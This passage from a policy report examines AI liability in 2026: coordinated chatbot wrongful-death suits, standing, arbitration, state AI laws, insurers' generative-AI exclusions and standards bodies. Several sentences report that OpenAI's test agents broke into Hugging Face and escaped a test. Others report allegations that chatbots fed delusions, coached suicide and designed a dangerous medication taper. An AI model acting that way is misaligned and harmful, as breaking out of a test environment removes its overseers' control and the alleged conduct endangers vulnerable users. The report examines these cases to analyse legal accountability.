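In February 2026 a judge combined 12 cases, including the Raines', for shared pretrial work. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) records that OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it. The order also froze the cases until a new judge took over, so the family lost the head start it had gained by suing first. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026)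 reports that there were 33 coordinated suits by December 1. More than 15 months after the Raines sued, there was no known ruling on the strength of their claims and no known trial date.

Coordination saves the families money because they can share documents and experts. It also means that an unfavourable ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product would affect them all.

### Newer suits

Some newer plaintiffs never used a chatbot. Families of people killed or wounded in a February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed seven suits against OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco, according to Michigan Public (2026). The families say the company had flagged the shooter's account for planning gun violence but did not tell the police. According to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), further suits filed in September allege that public-relations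 executives overrode the safety team's recommendation to alert the authorities, which OpenAI disputes. If the plaintiffs prove that allegation, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen the danger.

Two other suits concern Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. One is a state court case over his mother's death, and his estate filed the other in federal court. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause the estate's suit because the state case would not settle every claim (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)).

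Google faces what appears to be the first wrongful-death suit over its Gemini chatbot (Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*). Lawsuits now also allege harms beyond mental health. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). On October 13, a mother filed a proposed class action over OpenAI's collection of children's data. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts it among five private suits filed in two days, alongside the eight from attorneys general.

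### Verdicts and product changes

According to Moen, no court had found a chatbot maker liable for a death or injury by late October 2026. The nearest verdict is against social media companies. In November 2025 a California judge refused to let Section 230 end the cases about young users' mental health and sent three of them to trial (Atkins 2025, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*). In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded one young woman $6 million. The award is small for companies that each earn that much in minutes, but the verdict shows that a jury will accept a case built on a platform's design.

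Companies have changed their products before any verdict. Character.AI announced a separate model for teenagers in December 2024, the week two Texas families sued it, and stopped minors from having open-ended chats in November 2025. OpenAI published a post about helping people in distress the day the Raines sued it and introduced parental controls a month later. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

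The lawsuits were not the only reason for the changes. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including these two, to answer questions about companion chatbots. California was passing a law on them at the same time, and OpenAI said few people still chose GPT-4o. But the first changes came within days or weeks of a suit and before the FTC's order, so the suits probably prompted them.

### Standing, and why plaintiffs prefer state courts

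The main federal case on standing, *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), involved a crude automated system. The credit bureau TransUnion flagged customers whose first and last names matched a name on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. A car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because of the flag. He sued for himself and 8,184 others, and a jury awarded them more than $60 million.

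The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that only 1,853 class members had standing, because TransUnion had sent their reports to businesses. The other 6,332 had the same false label in their files, but nobody outside the company had seen it. The majority held that a risk of future harm alone is not enough for damages.

A death or serious injury easily meets this test, so standing is no obstacle for the Raines. The test could block people whom an AI tool has wrongly scored if no one has used the score yet. People who sue over data collection may also struggle to meet it.

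State courts set their own rules on standing. Justice Thomas, dissenting in *TransUnion*, noted that the decision might leave such class actions entirely to state judges. Companies often move large class actions to federal court, where they expect better treatment. If they then argue that the plaintiffs have no standing, the judge usually sends the case back to state court. But state rules vary. Since 2004, for instance, California has required private plaintiffs to have lost money or property to sue under its unfair competition law.

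### Arbitration clauses

Most consumers who accept an app's terms give up their right to a jury. OpenAI's terms for American users have required individual private arbitration of most disputes unless the user opts out within 30 days. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court upheld such clauses even where state law would not enforce the ban on class actions. Without a class action, a $50 claim is rarely worth bringing.

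In 2017 the CFPB issued a rule barring financial companies from using arbitration clauses to block class actions, but Congress cancelled it within months under the Congressional Review Act. The rule would have covered AI tools in lending, though not chatbots in general.

Arbitration clauses protect companies less against serious injury claims, because minors can generally cancel contracts and the victims of a shooting never agreed to OpenAI's terms. Companies still try to force such claims into arbitration. A Texas mother told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that Character.AI had forced her family into arbitration by citing terms her son had accepted at 15. She said those terms capped the company's liability at $100. Character.AI denied claiming any such limit in her case.

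According to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*, a federal judge would not let Microsoft send ChatGPT users' claims to arbitration, but their antitrust claim failed anyway. Arbitration clauses can also be expensive for companies. Amazon dropped its arbitration clause in 2021 because it had to pay fees on each of the more than 75,000 individual demands customers had filed.

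### Free speech and Section 230

An AI company has two defences that conflict, because Section 230 covers only other people's words and the First Amendment is most useful to a company that says the words are its own. Goldman thinks Character.AI avoided this problem by arguing that its users had a right to hear the words, without saying whose words they were. He thinks this gave up some of the best free-speech arguments, and it plainly confused the judge.

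Lawyers disagree about how much classifying chatbot output as speech would protect AI companies from lawsuits. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, says in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* that calling output speech does not automatically protect it, and that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide. In the same article, a defender of the companies argues that creators should not face a jury over behaviour that only a tiny fraction of the audience engages in. That argument is stronger for novels and films, which are the same for everyone, than for chatbots, which write to one person and can respond to signs that the person is in danger.

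### Secret settlements and cost

The public knows little about how Character.AI resolved its cases. Legal Newsline found few details of the Garcia settlement, and the terms are not on the docket. A settlement pays the family, which may need the money and may not want a trial about a child's death, but it gives other families no precedent and no documents to use. A Florida statute makes agreements that conceal a public hazard unenforceable, but a company can usually still keep the amount it paid secret.

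Most injury lawyers work for a share of the recovery, as the firms that states hire often do. Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* (2026) shows that lawyers in that case were soon fighting over the fees. Contingency fees let a family sue Google without paying anything up front, but they also mean that a few firms choose which cases to bring. The lawyers who asked for coordination in California expected to handle terabytes of data and many expert witnesses, and nobody would pay for that to recover a small loss.

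A defendant can also run out of money. Investors once valued Character.AI at more than $1 billion, but it went into bankruptcy in October, blaming "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Bankruptcy automatically pauses most private suits. States can generally keep enforcing consumer law against a bankrupt company, but they still have to wait with other creditors to collect any money.

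### Which state AI laws let people sue

California's SB 243, on companion chatbots, is the best-known AI law with a private right of action. Since January 2026, companies have had to tell users that they are talking to software if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Companies also need a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and every three hours they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation.

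| State law | Subject | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Companion chatbots | People injured by a violation |
| Oregon SB 1546 and Washington HB 2225, both from 2027 | Companion chatbots | Injured users, in Washington through the state's UDAP law |
| Illinois HB 3773 | Discrimination by employers using AI | Workers and applicants, after a complaint to a state agency |
| Tennessee ELVIS Act | AI imitations of a person's voice | The person, and in some cases a record company |
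| New York companion chatbot law | Companion chatbots | Attorney general only |
| California SB 53 | Safety of frontier models | Attorney general, though whistleblowers can sue over retaliation |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety of frontier models | Attorney general only |
| Texas AI act | Intentional misuse of AI | Attorney general only |
| Colorado SB 26-189, from 2027 | Automated decisions | Attorney general only |

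Legislators tend to allow private suits where a violation hurts an identifiable person, and to refuse them for frontier safety. Colorado is an exception. Its AI law covers decisions about people's jobs and housing but does not let those people sue, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026).

A law that only an attorney general can enforce may still help private plaintiffs. Courts in many states treat the breach of a safety statute as proof, or at least evidence, of negligence. Garcia based this argument on a Florida criminal law about sexual conduct toward minors, and Conway let it proceed. Someone injured by a developer's model could make the same argument if the developer had ignored the safety framework it published under SB 53, unless a court found that legislators meant to rule out that argument.

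### The case against private suits

Companies object that a private right of action turns small mistakes into ruinous claims. If an app failed to show one break reminder to each of a million young users, damages under SB 243 would total $1 billion at $1,000 per violation, even if almost no one was harmed. The worry is realistic, since White Castle faced $17 billion in potential damages under Illinois's biometric law. With so much money at stake, even a weak claim can force a company to settle, and a start-up may not survive the settlement. Goldman raises the possibility that plaintiffs' lawyers will "overrun and extinguish" the AI industry.

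Companies also say that an attorney general can weigh the public interest, while a private lawyer has reason to sue whenever a case pays. Juries in different states may demand different designs for the same model, so the patchwork argument applies to common-law suits too.

Supporters reply that attorneys general have limited staff and face elections, so a law that only they can enforce may go unused for years, as the Texas biometric law did. Legislators can also write laws that limit excessive damages. SB 243 already requires an actual injury, so most of the million users in the example could not sue. A cap on damages per person, like the one Illinois added in 2024, would lower the risk further while still allowing lawsuits.

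The industry's case against private lawsuits is stronger for suits seeking fixed penalties for paperwork errors than for suits over proven injuries. A state attorney general cannot easily replace injury suits, because state settlements often go to the state treasury rather than to families who need damages to pay medical bills.

### Discrimination

When software rejects an application, the applicant often doesn't know that software was involved, let alone that it treated people like them differently. One rejection is also weak evidence, because a pattern shows only across thousands of applicants, and the company holds that data.

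Private plaintiffs have made some progress anyway. In 2024 the tenant-screening company SafeRent paid about $2.3 million to settle claims that its scores hurt Black and Hispanic renters who used housing vouchers. It also agreed to stop scoring voucher holders for five years. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023 after more than 100 rejections from employers that used its hiring tools. In May 2025 a judge let his age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of applicants over 40 nationwide.

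The EEOC backed Mobley in 2024, before its leaders changed. In September 2025 it moved to close complaints that rested only on unintentional disparities. A worker must file with the EEOC before suing under the main federal job discrimination law, but the agency has to issue a notice of the right to sue if the worker asks for one after 180 days. When the EEOC withdraws, workers therefore lose its investigators and its support in court, but they can still sue.

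### Catastrophic risk

Private suits are much less useful against disasters that have not happened yet. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, ordinary users suffered no injury they could sue over. Hugging Face has the clearest claim, but it may not want a long lawsuit against a leading AI lab. The federal computer-crime statute also lets victims sue, but mainly over intentional break-ins, and a company whose agents escaped from a test would deny that it intended one.

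Courts can stop a dangerous activity before it causes harm, but they normally require proof that serious harm is very likely and imminent. A 1 percent chance of a catastrophe would not meet that standard, although it would be a very good reason for caution.

Damages also deter a company only up to the amount it can pay. Florida's complaint values OpenAI at more than $850 billion, so even seizing the whole company would cover less than half of a $2 trillion disaster. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that juries award extra punitive damages in smaller cases where the same carelessness could have caused a catastrophe. The company would then pay for the larger risk while it was still solvent. But the Supreme Court indicated in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual loss, so a near miss that did $1 million of damage would seldom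 cost the company more than about $10 million.

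## Insurers

A company that fears a large judgment can pay an insurer to bear most of it. The insurer then has its own reason to check whether the company's chatbot or hiring tool is safe, and it needs no agency's permission to do so. American insurers have checked the safety of boilers, buildings and cars this way for more than a century, but many have so far preferred to exclude AI risks from their policies.

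### How an insurer checks on a customer

An insured company has less reason to prevent accidents because it no longer pays for them itself, a problem economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurance reduces harm and sets out several defences insurers have against moral hazard.

Suppose a software firm wants liability cover for an AI tool that screens job applicants. The insurer sends a questionnaire about who tests the tool, how often, and whether a person can overrule it. It uses the answers to decide whether to cover the firm and at what price. The firm usually has to pay the first part of any loss, the deductible, so that it still has a reason to avoid losses. The policy may also require certain practices, such as a yearly audit. After a claim, the insurer investigates and can refuse to pay if the firm broke the terms.

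Insurers act on wrong answers from policyholders. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel the cyber policy of an Illinois electronics manufacturer after a ransomware attack. Travelers said the company had claimed to protect its systems with multifactor authentication, a second proof of identity at login, but had protected only its firewall that way. The company agreed to give up the policy.

### What a safeguard is worth

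Insurers can use price to encourage safeguards. Suppose an AI company has a 1 percent chance each year of losing a $50 million lawsuit. The insurer's expected loss is $500,000 a year. It adds a loading of, say, 40 percent for its expenses, its profit and the risk of a bad year, so the premium is $700,000. A safeguard that halves the chance of the judgment also halves the premium, so the company will install it if it costs less than $350,000 a year.

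The saving makes the most difference to a company that could not pay the judgment. An uninsured company with $5 million in assets can lose only $5 million, because bankruptcy wipes out the rest of the debt. Its expected loss is $50,000 a year, so the same safeguard is worth only $25,000 to it. Such a company would be unlikely to spend $700,000 on insurance unless a law, a lender or a customer required it. Customers often do, and Trout reports that AI developers practically need general liability and cyber policies to sell to large businesses.

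If Congress barred these lawsuits, the product would be just as dangerous, but the insurer would no longer expect to pay anything, so it would have no reason to charge for the risk or reward the safeguard. A cap on damages has a similar but milder effect.

| Rule on lawsuits | Premium without the safeguard | Premium with it | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full damages of $50 million | $700,000 | $350,000 | $350,000 |
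| Damages capped at $5 million | $70,000 | $35,000 | $35,000 |
| No lawsuits allowed | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The pressure insurers exert depends on liability, mostly under state law. Fewer FTC cases would change premiums very little as long as injured people can still sue. Penalties that state attorneys general win also matter less to insurers than injury claims, because many states restrict insurance coverage of fines.

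The policy also has to cover the kind of lawsuit brought. Liability policies normally cover accidents, not harm that a company chose to risk. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of social media addiction claims, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026). If judges treat chatbot suits the same way, insurers will have little reason to care how developers design chatbots.

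### Insurers exclude generative AI

Until recently most business policies did not mention AI. Insurers paid for AI losses under ordinary cover, an arrangement that coverage lawyers call "silent AI". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) dates the change to January 2026, when the Insurance Services Office (ISO) introduced optional AI exclusions. ISO, part of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard forms on which most general liability insurers base their policies.

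The broadest form, CG 40 47, removes coverage for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines as any machine-learning system trained on data that can create content or responses. Narrower forms exclude only advertising injuries, such as defamation, or only harm from a company's products and finished work. The phrase "arising out of" could be read broadly. If a ladder maker used a chatbot to draft its safety instructions and a customer fell, the insurer might argue that the whole claim arose out of AI.

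Some insurers have gone further. W. R. Berkley's exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Allen points out that a defendant could therefore lose its coverage merely because a complaint mentions AI.

According to Allen, more than 60 insurers had filed for AI exclusions by September, and state insurance commissioners had approved over 80 percent of the requests. Insurers that file do not have to use the exclusions, and AIG said it had no current plans to use its own. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that even Verisk did not know how many insurers were adopting the forms, and customers may resist them at renewal.

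Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, told the magazine that without exclusions an underwriter "might just walk away from the risk". That is a fair point, since a business would rather have fire and injury cover that excludes AI than no cover at all. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports a warning from John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". Brokers make money by selling cover, but Doyle's complaint is also valid for a customer who cannot tell whether a claim "arises out of" AI.

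One good reason for insurers to be cautious is that they can't see what their customers do with AI. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters in the London insurance market, surveyed 144 market participants in 2025 and concluded that "insurers are remote to insureds' use of AI". An insurer that cannot verify a safeguard has to charge careful and careless companies the same, so the $350,000 saving disappears.

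The other reason is that AI losses may all come at once. If an insurer covers 1,000 companies like the one in the example and their accidents are unrelated, it can expect about ten judgments a year, costing $500 million against premiums of $700 million. But if all 1,000 rely on one model, and a fault in it harms all their customers at once, the insurer may pay nothing for decades and then owe $50 billion in a single year. This risk is realistic because over 80 percent of deployments depend on three model providers, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for an AI insurance market.

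Allen argues that the exclusions already work like strict regulation, because many companies treat an activity they cannot insure as forbidden. The evidence for this is thin so far. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that business spending on frontier AI grew by more than 300 percent in 2025, when insurers were already beginning to pull back. Fathom, a nonprofit that wants states to license private AI auditors, paid for Allen's research, which recommends licensed auditors among other measures.

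AI exclusions weaken oversight if companies keep using AI without coverage. The companies remain liable, but no insurer asks about their AI or lowers their premiums for adding safeguards. A small firm that could never pay a large judgment then has little reason to be careful.

### Specialist cover and its audits

A few insurers sell the cover that others are removing. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It concludes that insurers are specializing by type of AI risk, some in models that become less accurate and others in false answers or deepfake fraud. The paper relies on insurers' public statements, so it probably overstates what policies would pay.

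The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. It agrees on an accuracy target with the customer and pays if the model falls short. Armilla, which is backed by insurers at Lloyd's, covers up to $25 million in losses from failures such as false answers. Beazley asks about a company's AI governance before providing cover.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up where Trout works, has the strictest published conditions. It insures AI agents for up to $50 million, but only if the customer meets AIUC's safety standard, AIUC-1. Outside testers check compliance every quarter. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became a named policyholder in February 2026. No federal official has to approve the arrangement, and a change of president does not affect the contract. However, the arrangement applies only to companies that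 want the insurance, and AIUC, which wrote the standard, earns money when more customers meet it.

These sums are small beside the largest AI companies' exposure. OpenAI reportedly had about $300 million of cover for AI risks in late 2025. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026), insurance did not fully pay for Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. In the filing, Anthropic also warns investors that a catastrophe could exceed what insurers can cover.

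Developers' contracts shift much of the remaining risk to their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at the previous twelve months' fees, except for intellectual property claims. An insurer can therefore put more pressure on a hospital that uses a chatbot than on the company that built the chatbot, although only that company can fix the model.

### After the 2026 break-ins

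The summer's break-ins gave insurers a new kind of loss to consider but have led to few visible changes. Verisk confirmed on July 10 that it was drafting exclusions for agentic AI (systems that act on their own). OpenAI disclosed 11 days later that its models had broken into Hugging Face, so the disclosure cannot have prompted the work.

Security officers started to reread their companies' cyber insurance policies. According to Allen, guidance written with input from about 700 of them advised companies to check how these policies define a "user". If the word covers only employees and contractors, the insurer may not pay for damage caused by an AI agent.

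Anthropic disclosed in an October filing that its directors' and officers' insurance was getting more expensive. The incidents may have contributed, but a company about to sell shares to the public would expect to pay more anyway. Insurers respond mainly to claims, and the break-ins have produced few. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power for shared defences and a full log of what the agents did. OpenAI had not agreed to either by September.

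### How insurers left pollution

Insurers abandoned pollution cover in much the same order. From 1973 the standard liability policy excluded pollution unless it was "sudden and accidental". Courts in several states read "sudden" to mean unexpected, so insurers had to pay for leaks that had lasted years. In 1980 the Superfund law made companies liable for cleaning up old waste sites, even if dumping there had been legal at the time. By 1986 ISO had replaced the old wording with a nearly total exclusion. A specialist market for pollution cover then grew slowly.

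Insurers withdrew from pollution coverage as liability grew, soon after Anne Gorsuch's cuts at the EPA. Greater liability gives insurers more reason to care about safety only if they can estimate the losses and charge enough to cover them. If liability is unpredictable, they may stop offering coverage.

### Fuel tanks in three states

The best evidence that insurers can reduce accidents comes from petrol stations. In 1988 the EPA required owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they could pay for leaks, with at least $1 million of cover per incident. Private cover was scarce and expensive, so Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds, paid for largely by fuel taxes. An owner typically paid about $100 a year per tank, however old or rusty the tank was.

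By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax, but Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 its tank owners had to buy private insurance. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) uses this policy difference to compare leaks in the three states from 1990 to 2003.

Private insurers based their premiums on risk. One charged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for the oldest single-walled tanks. Another refused to insure a set of bare steel tanks from 1975 that had no rust protection. Tank owners in Michigan responded by closing or replacing old tanks sooner.

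| | Sites with a leak per 100 a year, 1990–94 | Same, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (state fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (state fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Michigan's leak rate fell by 1.53 leaks per 100 sites more than Illinois's, a difference of nearly a quarter of Michigan's original rate. Over eight years, Michigan avoided more than 3,000 leaks and about $400 million in cleanup costs as a result. Sites closed at about the same rate in both states, so a higher closure rate does not explain Michigan's improvement. Roughly half of its advantage over Illinois came from sites that stayed open, and the other half came from the closure of sites that were especially likely to leak.

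Three states are a small sample, and Michigan began with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve. Owners with private insurance might also have concealed leaks to avoid higher premiums. Yin and colleagues think this unlikely, because inspectors test the ground when a tank closes and the penalty for failing to report a leak was $11,000 a day. The result is persuasive for tanks, although Yin and colleagues wanted to see it repeated in other states.

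Tank insurance worked under conditions that are harder to find in AI. Federal law required every tank owner to buy insurance and report leaks, and insurers could judge a tank's risk by its age and material. So even the best example of private insurers doing a regulator's work depended on federal requirements. AI companies have no general duty to insure, and nobody has an equally simple way to tell a safe model from a dangerous one.

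### Do insurers make good regulators?

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in 2012 that insurers do much of what a regulator does, because they must judge which precautions are worthwhile, watch how customers behave and verify harm afterwards. Optimists can point to insurers that, as Trout recounts, have enforced private safety codes, audited their customers and paid for safety research.

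Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also law professors, replied in 2022 that insurers often do this badly. Some underprice policies to win customers or fail to coordinate with each other, and some help customers comply only on paper or keep damaging information out of court. An insurer gains when a customer becomes safer in the middle of a policy, but it eventually collects lower premiums if the whole industry becomes safer. An insurer that pays for safety research also shares the benefit with rivals that paid nothing.

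Cyber insurance is the closest test. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, praises cyber insurers for using long questionnaires and charging lower premiums to companies with good safeguards. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, a cybersecurity scholar, were much more critical in 2025. Allen reports that they found insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, enforced their security requirements inconsistently and routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which may have helped to finance the attackers.

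The sceptics have the stronger case on cyber insurance, with one exception. After ransomware losses rose sharply around 2020, many insurers refused to cover companies without multifactor authentication, and a lot of companies installed it. Insurers seem to require safeguards when losses are high and the safeguard is easy to check. AI insurers have few losses to learn from yet, and it is much harder to verify that a chatbot handles suicidal users well than to check a login setting.

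Abraham is more hopeful that insurers will cover AI. In May 2026 he and Catherine Sharkey, another law professor, predicted that fears about its insurability would prove "exaggerated or unwarranted", because existing policies already pay some AI claims and they expect a dedicated market to grow as it did for cyber. This is consistent with his doubts about insurers as regulators, since cyber insurance became a large business without doing much to make its customers secure.

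Trout expects insurers to help most with catastrophes that would hurt people other than the developer's customers. Developers already have a reason to protect customers, who can abandon a harmful product, but strangers have no such influence. Because policies almost always exclude the likely forms of catastrophe, such as nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, Trout concludes that insurers will not take on this role unless a law requires it.

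### Proposals for compulsory insurance

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has called for governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each American reactor operator buys private insurance. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the operators contribute to a shared pool. In return, the act limits their liability.

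For AI, Trout favours a narrow mandate that would require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes only, ideally through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. The members would pay for each other's disasters, so they would have a reason to inspect each other. Trout would not let a developer rely solely on a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent, because the risk would stay within the same company. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly looked into captives.

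Allen notes that the nuclear comparison has limits. There are only about a hundred reactors, at known sites and under one regulator, whereas a faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of unrelated businesses. Allen describes an industry proposal in which developers would carry about $500 million of private cover, with a shared pool in the low tens of billions above that and the federal government behind both. If taxpayers cover the worst disasters without charging developers, developers have less reason to prevent them, so a generous federal backstop could weaken oversight even while making insurance easier to buy.

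States can impose such duties themselves. California already makes companies that test self-driving cars on its roads show that they can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or their own funds.

### The McCarran-Ferguson Act

States regulate insurance in the United States, and Congress has given their rules unusual protection from federal law. In 1944 the Supreme Court ruled that insurance sold across state lines was interstate commerce, which exposed state rules to challenge under federal law. Congress responded the next year with the McCarran-Ferguson Act. Under the act, a general federal statute does not override a state law regulating the business of insurance unless the statute "specifically relates to the business of insurance". Lawyers call this reverse preemption because the state law prevails over the federal one.

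Colorado passed a law in 2021 that bars insurers from using algorithms that discriminate unfairly, and many other states have adopted guidance from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners on insurers' own use of AI. Because of the McCarran-Ferguson Act, a federal ban on state AI laws that did not mention insurance would probably leave these rules in force. The act also removes one of the grounds that Trump's December 2025 order suggested for suing states, since it lets states regulate insurance without the usual limits on burdening interstate commerce. It also limits the FTC, which can apply its own statute to insurance only where state law does not regulate the business.

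The act does not exempt state insurance laws from the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, as the Supreme Court held in *Metropolitan Life v. Ward* (1985). The Justice Department argued that Colorado's AI Act violated that guarantee. The president's foreign policy can also override state insurance law. In 2003 the Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose policies sold in Europe in the Nazi era, because it interfered with the president's agreements with other governments.

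Congress can also legislate on insurance, as it did after the insurance shortage of the 1980s. The Liability Risk Retention Act of 1986 lets businesses with similar risks form their own insurer, license it in one state and operate nationwide, exempt from most of the other states' insurance rules. AI developers could use it to set up a mutual insurer. A hostile Congress could use the same power to bar states from requiring audits or safety conditions in AI insurance policies.

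A simpler option for Congress would be to bar injury suits against AI developers. McCarran-Ferguson protects state insurance law but not the right to sue an AI company, so the statute would not need to mention insurance. Insurers would lose their interest in developers' safety even though the rules they work under stayed the same.

A state law requiring AI developers to buy insurance would probably also fall outside the act's protection, because it regulates the developers rather than the insurers. Whether a federal statute blocked it would depend on that statute's wording. The June House draft's ban on state laws about developing AI models would probably have covered an insurance requirement. Insurance is not among the state duties that the FRONTIER Act would block, so a state could try to require it and leave insurers to demand the audits.

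## Standards bodies

The insurer AIUC wrote its own safety standard and makes its customers follow it. Most standards come from organizations that can't require anyone to follow them. A technical standard describes how to build, test or manage something, and a company can ignore it without penalty unless a contract, a statute, a court, a government buyer or a foreign law gives it force. A hostile administration can therefore weaken an AI standard by rewriting the text or by removing whatever made companies follow it.

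### How a standard comes to bind a company

Contracts are the simplest way to enforce a standard without federal regulators. Card networks such as Visa helped write a security standard for payment data in 2004, and shops that fail to meet it risk fines and may lose the ability to take cards. The nearest equivalent in AI is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organizations manage their AI, published in December 2023. It requires a written policy, an assessment of how each system could affect people, internal audits and regular reviews by senior managers. Outside firms can inspect and certify companies. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025, and Microsoft asks some of its AI suppliers for one. A supplier without a certificate might lose a customer that requires one, even if the federal government stops enforcing AI rules.

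A statute can give legal force to a standard through a safe harbor. In 2018, Ohio gave businesses a defence to some data breach lawsuits if their security programs reasonably conformed to a recognized framework. The Texas AI act has a narrower safe harbor, which protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially follows a recognized risk framework. This clause does not protect a company that follows a framework but first learns of the violation from the attorney general.

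Judges and juries also use standards to decide whether a company took reasonable care. In July 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, warned of "emotional entanglement" with chatbots in a guide to the risks of generative AI. Adam Raine died nine months later, so his parents could cite the guide as evidence that developers had fair warning. The law firm Ropes & Gray observes that voluntary frameworks with broad industry support tend to become standards of care. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity* (2026) similarly predicts that plaintiffs could use NIST's draft guidance on AI and cybersecurity as a benchmark.

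A company can also cite its compliance with a standard in its own defence, but judges don't have to accept compliance as enough. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, although few tugs carried them at the time. The court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

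Federal officials can do little about this use of standards. Even if NIST withdrew its 2024 guide, the guide would still be evidence of what developers could have known that year.

Government buyers can write a standard into their purchasing rules, and foreign governments can write one into laws that American companies must obey abroad. The main example of such a law is the European Union's AI Act.

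### Who controls the writers

| Body | Who controls it | AI work | What a hostile administration can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST and its testing centre, CAISI | The Commerce Secretary, and through the Secretary the president | AI Risk Management Framework (2023), tests of advanced models | Rewrite or withdraw any document, move or dismiss staff |
| ISO and IEC | National standards bodies, one per country | ISO/IEC 42001 | Pull federal experts off the committees |
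| IEEE | Its members, mostly engineers, worldwide | Standards on ethical design (2021) and algorithmic bias (2024) | Apply export controls and sanctions |
| CEN and CENELEC | National bodies of 34 European countries, drafting at the European Commission's request | Standards for the EU's AI Act | Put trade pressure on the EU |

The American National Standards Institute, a private nonprofit, is the American member of ISO, so a president cannot take the country out of ISO with an executive order. The institute also runs the secretariat of the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, which gives American companies a strong position there even if federal experts stop participating.

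Federal action can still affect the private bodies, though. IEEE, an American organization, barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers for its journals in May 2019, after the Commerce Department restricted dealings with the Chinese company. IEEE reversed the decision within days, once it had assurances from the department.

Federal officials can also target a private evaluator's customers. In June 2025 the FTC approved a merger between two advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic, on condition that the new company not coordinate with others to steer advertising away from publishers over their politics. The agency was concerned about collusion, a normal concern in a merger case. But NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites for advertisers, sued the FTC in February 2026, arguing that the condition was meant to cut off its business. An evaluator that marked AI models down for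 racial bias could face similar pressure on its customers, particularly since the FTC's proposed policy statement treats some corrections for bias as deception.

### What happened at NIST

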